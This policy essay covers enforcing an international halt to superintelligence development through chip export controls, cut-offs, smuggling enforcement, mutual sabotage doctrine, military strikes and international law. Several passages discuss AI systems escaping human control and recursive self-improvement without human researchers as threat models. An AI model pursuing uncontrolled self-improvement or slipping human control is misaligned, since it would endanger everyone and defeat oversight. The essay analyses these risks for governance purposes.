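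Domestic law can make a promise harder to withdraw. President Barack Obama lifted American sanctions on Iran mainly through waivers that he and his successors had to keep renewing. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel the deal. Trump ended the relief without asking Congress. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be a stronger commitment, but Trump withdrew from the Senate-approved 1987 missile treaty in 2019.

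In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. Nobody has tested this in court, and a later Congress could repeal it. Congress could pass the same kind of law for a halt and approve several years of funding at once. The consortium in North Korea might have avoided its debts if it had not depended on yearly votes in Congress. A Chinese law would reassure other countries less, because the Communist Party's leaders can change it without facing an independent legislature or court.

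### Handing over chips or keeping them under watch

Chips are easier to exchange in steps than nuclear weapons are. A country that gives up nine of its ten bombs can still destroy a city, but each lot of chips that leaves a country lengthens its breakout time. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a very large training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months. With half of those chips, the run would take almost eight months, and with a tenth of them, more than three years.

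Chips are also easier to replace than Ukraine's warheads, but mainly for countries that can make them. If the United Arab Emirates surrendered its chips and then lost the promised payments, it would have to buy new ones from the governments that had cheated it. China could replace at least some from its own factories. A small importer therefore has more reason than China to demand payment in advance.

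The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem because members normally keep their chips in registered buildings and use them for permitted work. A government that felt cheated could expel the inspectors and resume training. Being able to restart makes joining less risky, as it did for North Korea when it froze its reactor at Yongbyon, but it also makes the treaty easier to break. North Korea restarted the reactor about three months after the oil shipments stopped, and a country that kept 100,000 chips could resume training in days. Leaving chips in place therefore works only if the response to a violation is fast.

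A leading country that paused could permanently lose its lead, even if it kept its chips at home. If the United States stopped work for two years while others learned from its existing models, restarting its computers would not restore its lead. China would have a similar worry if it had been catching up quickly. Neither country can hold back part of its pause as security, so their main protection is to stop at the same time.

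*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of chip that would allow an intermediate arrangement. One can work together only in small fixed groups, and the other stops working unless it receives a new licence. Some of this hardware is not yet ready for use, according to the paper. A country could keep such chips for its hospitals and businesses but could no longer quickly start a large training run. With licensed chips, though, it would depend on whoever issued the licences. After what happened to Iran's money, few governments would accept that dependence if Washington or Beijing alone could withhold the licences.

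## AI chips as a penalty and a reward

Most countries depend on a few foreign companies for their AI chips. The parties to the treaty could refuse to sell chips to governments that stayed out or cheated, and sell them to governments that complied. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It acted out of rivalry rather than to enforce a treaty, but the results are the best evidence of how a cut-off affects a large country that resists it.

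### Who makes the chips

American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. Without any one of these suppliers, the others could not finish a leading chip, so a few governments could cut off nearly every country from these chips.

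China is the main exception, because it makes AI chips of its own. It makes far fewer than it wants. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The group's longer report on Huawei explains the gap:

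- Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.
- ASML cannot sell its most advanced machines to China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for the ASML machines until after 2030.
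- Memory is the tightest limit for now. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

At present, a country outside the treaty could not buy many chips from China either. Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

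### How American law reaches foreign factories

American export controls cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American software or technology, or made it in a factory whose main equipment was built with such technology. The rule applies to products going to a country or company, or intended for a use, that the US government has listed. For example, TSMC uses American design software, so it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to ship an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to a Chinese customer, as the Compute Law Blog explains.

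The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions because they had similar controls. Foreign companies comply mainly because they cannot work without American software and machines.

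Suppliers can still be fooled about who is buying. Epoch AI reports that engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

This rule would let a halt cover chip factories in places that had not joined, such as Taiwan. But it is an American rule, and a president could suspend it in a dispute with the other members. It also does not apply to a Chinese factory that uses only Chinese tools. Unless China passed a matching law, the cut-off would not cover chips from such factories, and it would miss more chips as the Chinese industry grew.

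### What happens to a country that is cut off

Suppose a country outside the treaty owns 10,000 H100s when the parties stop supplying it. It can no longer buy chips or rent them in members' data centres. If a tenth of its working chips fail each year, about half will still work after six and a half years.

The table shows how long this country would need, at the chip speed assumed earlier, for a very large training run that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. There is no allowance for chips that fail during the run. The last column uses the estimate, cited in the MIRI draft, that the operations needed for a given result fall to a third each year.

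| Start of the run | Working chips | Length of run with today's methods | Length of run if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 10,000 | 38 months | 38 months |
| 1 year later | 9,000 | 42 months | 14 months |
| 2 years later | 8,100 | 47 months | 5 months |
| 3 years later | 7,290 | 52 months | 2 months |

Better training methods affect how dangerous the stock is far more than chip failures do. With these numbers, the stock becomes less dangerous over time only if methods improve by less than about 11% a year. After five years of much faster improvement, even 500 H100s could complete the run in about five months, whereas today they would need more than 60 years. A cut-off therefore delays the run by a few years unless the treaty also slows research on training methods, in non-parties as well as members.

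Old chips lose their commercial value much faster than they wear out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a stock of chips just big enough to train a leading model is about a seventeenth of what is needed two years later, so a company racing its competitors is badly hurt if it can't buy new chips. Under a halt, the leaders would stop too, so a non-party would only have to pass a fixed level, and its old chips would remain good enough to do so for as long as they ran.

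The parties should therefore not count on chips ageing. A cut-off works mainly by preventing countries with few chips from getting more, and most countries have few. A country that already owned 100,000 H100s, enough to complete the run in under four months, would have to join the treaty or face stronger measures.

### What the controls have done to China

China has far more chips than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had computing power equal to roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The controls have made it hard for China to build the largest data centres, but they have not taken these chips away.

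In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's biggest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It used satellite images of the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate the site's electricity use, then worked out which Huawei chips would have been on sale when each building opened. It put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, the model in which engineers found Taiwanese and Korean parts, so even this site probably relies on foreign suppliers.

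Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap if China spreads its chips over more sites. Nvidia had a long lead before the controls began, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. The gap in models is also smaller than the gap in chips. Chinese companies have stayed competitive by building models cheaply, and also by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying from American models.

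#### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Cases identified by prosecutors and journalists add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI assumes that they find only about a quarter of what smugglers divert, which accounts for much of the uncertainty. A separate estimate based on sellers in China gave a similar figure. An earlier search by CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

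Trade records also suggest this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang over an alleged scheme in which a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers and passed many of them on to China. On 8 December they added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.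 Epoch AI counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases separately, so its list of cases may be too long if both involve some of the same servers. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

Smugglers have probably moved enough chips for several forbidden projects. But much of the trade is in lots of a few hundred chips, and a secret project would have to gather many of these lots in one place. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and American prosecutors cannot reach the markets there. If China joined a halt, its police could close them.

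#### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies could lawfully rent restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

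A new American rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anyone who exports or passes on these chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, and it also covers owners who change the use of chips they already have. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

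The threshold for "significant" equals about 760 H100s, counted across all of an operator's linked sites. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The American rule suits its purpose of keeping China from training the largest models, but a halt would need a much lower threshold.

Early signs suggest that losing rented chips slows Chinese AI companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November date for a new flagship model, and the rule could delay the model into 2027. But one of the sources blamed the existing delay partly on American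 companies' defences against distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs like one three or four times its size.

Moonshot's forecast describes a slowdown, not a halt. A company that takes twice as long to produce each model gives other governments more time to respond, but it still produces the models.

### Substitutes and retaliation

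A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a reason to make its own. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode). DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 of the 950DT version in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of that version this year, so the plan would use about half of them.

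Training a model is harder than running a finished one, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that an earlier DeepSeek model was late because the company tried to use Huawei chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, reported that its chip beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Beating an older Nvidia chip on selected tests is much easier than making millions of chips, and on Epoch AI's figures China will still be well behind in 2030. But each year of cut-off brings more money for Chinese factories, which weakens the threat of another year.

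China can also withhold goods that other countries need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short. The same month, Washington stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls, but it reversed the decision in July. According to SemiAnalysis, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were necessary to restart China's shipments of key materials. The United States thus used some of its leverage over chips to get magnets, and received no restraint on AI in return.

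That October, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The next month, China suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The controls would threaten other countries less than the rare-earth rules do, since few countries depend on Chinese AI that they cannot download. They could be more useful in a halt, because a government that can license exports of AI clusters can also refuse them to a non-party. The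 proposal would therefore give China some of the legal powers that a joint cut-off would require.

### Selling chips in return for restraint

The United States sells some chips to China on conditions. Under a rule from January 2026, officials review export license applications for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply, and an American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must vet its own customers and keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). These conditions govern who uses the chips, and a treaty that rewarded restraint would add conditions on how they use them, such as a registered site,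 inspectors and a limit on training.

One argument for such a trade is that the offer is losing value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. If American negotiators wait, China may no longer need the chips. Lawful sales could also draw buyers away from smugglers. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US government allowed H20 sales again. Inspectors can also count chips in a registered building much more easily than smuggled ones.

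The main argument against offering chips as a reward is that they would shorten China's breakout time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so those sales would raise China's stock from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. A secret run using the same share of China's chips would then take two months instead of five. The United States would have given China the means to break its promise, and could not get the chips back.

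China might also refuse the chips. After the United States lifted its curbs on the H20 in 2025, China restricted imports, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist. Having been cut off before, China may prefer slower chips that nobody can withhold. It may also see the curbs as a hostile measure that the United States owed it to lift, and give little in return.

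A halt would also make chips less valuable to the companies that now want them most. Moonshot needs overseas computing to train its next major model, and a halt would forbid that training. Moonshot would still need chips to serve its customers, as would Chinese hospitals, banks and factories, but Beijing would accept less restraint in exchange for chips than the present shortage suggests.

These objections apply less to rented chips than to exported ones, because the owner can withdraw access at once. If China accepted inspections, the United States could first relax the remote-access rule and let Chinese companies rent more computing power in countries such as Malaysia. The Business Times reported that by late November Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so there is spare capacity to offer. Once inspections had worked for a year or two,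 the United States could also allow small shipments of chips into China.

China would object that the United States could switch off those computers, though spreading the chips across several member states would partly address this. American officials also justify the current controls on general national security grounds, and a future administration could restore them for the same reason even if China had kept every promise about superintelligence. Unless the treaty ruled that out, China would have reason to treat the offer as temporary and keep building its own factories.

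## Sabotage and military force as a last resort

Refusing to sell chips can delay a country that has few of them, and sanctions can make a government poorer, but neither is likely to stop a training run that will finish in four months. Governments that discover such a run halfway through have about two months to act. If the violator won't stop when asked, they can either disable the project or let it finish. This is why proposals for a halt tend to include force as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published on the website for his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that members may need military force against a state determined to press ahead.

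The notes to Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty compare a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If that is right, a limited strike to prevent it would do much less harm than letting it be built, but if the danger is far smaller, the treaty would permit wars over computers that the danger doesn't justify.

### Mutual sabotage

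Some strategists expect governments to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the best-known version of this argument. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

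Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it might gain weapons that overcome China's nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, the system might kill everyone. Chinese leaders would be in danger either way, so they would rather disable the project than wait. American leaders can foresee this and therefore don't start, and Chinese leaders hold back for the same reason.

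Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. A leading project needs enormous data centres, which cannot currently be defended against the fastest missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage them. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against other things valued by the country running the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect strikes would probably be unnecessary.

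"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't propose a halt. It calls a moratorium without verification "toothless" and argues that governments would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. Mutual sabotage would postpone superintelligence while ordinary AI services continued, and the standoff is not meant to last for decades. But some of the paper's measures for keeping the standoff stable would also suit a treaty. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, accept inspections, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them.

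### Would the threat deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an advantage over MAIM because a missile launch is unmistakable and its target usually knows who fired. A government watching a foreign AI project would have to judge a model's capabilities from outside, and the developer might spread the work over several sites. Jason Ross Arnold treats this difficulty of observation as the central problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

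In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that MAIM is circular because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a government may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to an unrestrained race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a halt, which would start with registered chips and inspectors.

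Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement without human researchers. A company might, for example, run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the company would do a decade of research in a year.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because recursive self-improvement might move too fast for anyone to respond. The share of research that AI does also rises gradually, so there may be no particular day when a rival crosses the line. The speed-up Amodei described in 2026 supports him, because no government is known to have responded to it with sabotage.

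Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a gradual rise in automated research would be less obvious than a nationwide blackout. Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The MIRI draft does this by limiting training compute and unregistered chips, though these limits would also forbid a lot of harmless work.

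Sabotage may also achieve too little. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage and can switch off the power when an attack starts to destroy hardware. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both without stopping them. Even air strikes have not stopped AI development in any game he has seen, though he admits his sample is small.

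Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to give up its project in advance, because it loses the project either way. Suppose a project costs 10 and superintelligence would be worth 100. If p is the chance that sabotage stops the project in time, the project is worth 100(1 − p) − 10 on average, so a government would go ahead unless p was at least 90%.

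Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a government that carries on, because protecting a project from sabotage costs money and slows the research. In the example, if protection raised the cost from 10 to 30, a 70% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter. A treaty could lower the required chance further by giving the violator more to lose, such as its chip supply and its trade, so sabotage would deter better as part of a halt than alone.

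The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. The United States could also protect its data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that threatening its project is self-defence.

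Two of the RAND critics have since suggested alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that countries become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. A government that expected to survive a rival's success would have less reason to attack. However, this resilience offers little protection if the rival loses control of a system far more capable than people.

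### What happened to nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and the results are the closest evidence of whether force could help enforce a halt to superintelligence. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. For years, many people saw the raid as a model of successful prevention.

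Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, revised that view in 2011 using Iraqi sources. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Still, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme. American planners began that war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors afterwards found more than 20.

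The Israeli attack on Syria in September 2007 went better. It destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt it. American officials said North Korea had helped build the reactor, so Syria could not easily replace it alone. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to say little and not retaliate. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the raid and may be part of the reason Syria did not rebuild.

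Sabotage without bombs caused a shorter delay. Around 2009–10, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during that period, and that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it then fixed.

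Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied such attacks as a group and concluded in 2011 that some had delayed the target's progress, but that the conditions behind those successes were unlikely to recur. In 2010 they had examined which programmes governments attacked, or seriously considered attacking, between 1941 and 2000. The most likely targets were highly autocratic states, states that had already fought the attacker and states whose foreign policies conflicted with the attacker's. This suggests that if a treaty let any member decide alone to use force, members might be readier to bomb an old enemy than a friend with an equally dangerous project.

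Iran has since become the largest test. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and killing its scientists on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined the attack on 22 June. Trump said the main sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was probably closer to two years.

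Before that war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost track of the stock. The American and Israeli attack that began on 28 February 2026 did much wider damage and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The two bombing campaigns wrecked the plants that made the 60% uranium, but in November inspectors were still seeking access to the Isfahan tunnels and it was still unclear what had happened to the stock.

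The second campaign also illustrates the harm that poor information can cause. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* reports that a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab killed nearly 100 children. Later press reports put the number at about 120 and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Officials searching for a secret data centre among thousands of ordinary buildings could make a similar mistake.

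### From reactors to data centres

Data centres can be hit. In March 2026, during the same war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes this as probably the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company.

The time an attack would gain depends on the share of chips it destroyed. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would need just under four months for a very large training run. Destroying 11% of them would add about two weeks to the run, and destroying 90% would extend it to more than three years. Partial sabotage is therefore almost useless against a nearly finished project, unless it also destroys the saved copies of the model.

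An attack on AI chips could have a longer effect than an attack on centrifuges. Iran could make its own replacement centrifuges, but most countries cannot make advanced chips, and nobody would sell them any under a halt. Destroying the only large stock of chips in a country that cannot make them might have a lasting effect, as the raid on Syria's reactor did. But China could rebuild from its own factories, and Iraq's response to the bombing of its reactor suggests that China would do so more secretly and with more determination.

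Researchers and methods would survive an attack. Iraq still had its nuclear scientists after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and an AI developer would still have people who knew how to train the model and perhaps an almost finished copy in another building. A two-year delay would help governments sustain a halt for decades only if they used it to bring in inspectors or remove the chips. Otherwise they would have to attack again, knowing less each time about where the targets were.

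### What the law permits

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal, so governments can't avoid the rule by making threats they hope never to carry out. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

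A halt would have the firmest legal basis if the UN Security Council authorised it. The Council could declare a forbidden project a threat to the peace, order every country to stop such work and authorise force against one that refused. Its orders bind all members of the United Nations, including those outside the treaty. But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, who could therefore protect themselves and their allies. The permanent members could save time by agreeing in advance on a resolution that named the forbidden work, though any of them might still veto an attack.

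Without the Council, a government would have to claim self-defence. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XII* does so in advance, on the ground that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act:

- Some read the Charter literally and require an armed attack to have begun.
- Others allow force against an imminent attack. They often cite an American note to Britain in the 1840s, which required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation.
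- A smaller group would go further. Grimal and Pollard (2023) argue for allowing force against a threat that is latent and not yet imminent.

Practice gives the third view little support. Israel defended the Osirak raid as self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it, though it imposed no penalty. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that governments have since stretched a narrow exception into a general licence for preventive force, citing the conflict between Israel and Iran. The Center for International Policy likewise describes the 2026 attack on Iran as part of a pattern in which the United States treats the ban on force as optional. The more often governments ignore the ban without consequences, the less the law will restrain an attack on a data centre, whether or not the evidence for the attack is good.

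Attacking a forbidden training run would be hard to justify as self-defence, even on the broader readings. The run is not an armed attack, and the developers may intend no harm. If the danger is that they will lose control of the AI, the attacking state would be defending itself against an accident. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but that plea cannot excuse aggression.

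Cyber sabotage is easier to fit within the law than military force. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the American military academy, argues that most operations that corrupt data or disrupt a system would not amount to a use of force. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state has said so. Sabotage below that level can still breach the target's sovereignty, but the attacker would not have to prove self-defence.

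A treaty might supply another legal basis, because a state can consent to foreign forces acting on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts if the government later objects. In 2015 the Union dropped a plan to send troops to Burundi after the country's government refused them. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A clause on protective actions would therefore strengthen the case for seizing or disabling chips in a member state, but many lawyers would doubt that it could authorise bombing a member that had withdrawn its consent.

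The treaty could not authorise attacks on a non-party. Members would still need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, just as they would without the treaty. For the drafts' threat against non-parties to be lawful, negotiators would have to obtain a Council resolution alongside the treaty.

Even when a state may lawfully use force, it may not strike every target. The law of war protects civilian buildings unless they contribute effectively to military action. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), commercial data centres that support military AI may sometimes qualify as targets. A company training a forbidden model to sell to businesses would be a harder case, since its data centre might have no military use yet. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises a similar question about staff, who are normally protected but may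 lose that protection if they take a direct part in hostilities.

Lawyers are only beginning to deal with AI in these terms. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. The next month, Future of Citizenship asked in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Governments have no settled answer, and a treaty should provide one before anyone needs it.

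### Nuclear-armed targets

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran, Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons when their programmes were attacked, whereas the United States and China, the main countries MAIM concerns, both have many. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They did not do so, and China tested its first weapon in 1964.

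A threat to attack a nuclear-armed state is less credible because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. The attack would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If the government considers nuclear war equally bad, the attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of starting one was below 10%. The rival can make the same estimate and may decide that the threat is a bluff. If the government put the risk of catastrophe at only 2%, the same attack would be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war was below 1%, so a government that doubts the danger of superintelligence will struggle to convince anyone that it would attack.

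Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers at Russian air bases, some of them nuclear-capable, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries were already at war, and losing some bombers did not threaten the Russian government's survival. An attack meant to stop a country from winning a decisive advantage could look much more like the start of a larger assault, especially if it also hit power stations or military networks.

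The threat of force is therefore strongest against states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. Chip controls and trade penalties can also restrain these states best. North Korea has nuclear weapons but few advanced chips, so members could more safely rely on denying it chips than on attacking it. Against the United States, China or Russia, covert sabotage is more plausible than an air strike, because the victim may not be sure who did it and can choose not to respond. But sabotage is also the option least likely to stop a well-funded project for long.

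## Holding the United States and China to an agreement

Most penalties work because a strong state or a coalition imposes them on a weaker state. No state or coalition is strong enough to do this to the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons and can veto action by the UN Security Council, and no court can enforce a judgement against either. Under a halt, the main restraint on each would be the other's likely response.

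### The plan for sure punishment

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed a stricter agreement, offering to give them up to an international authority that would control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. President Harry Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a UN commission on 14 June as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

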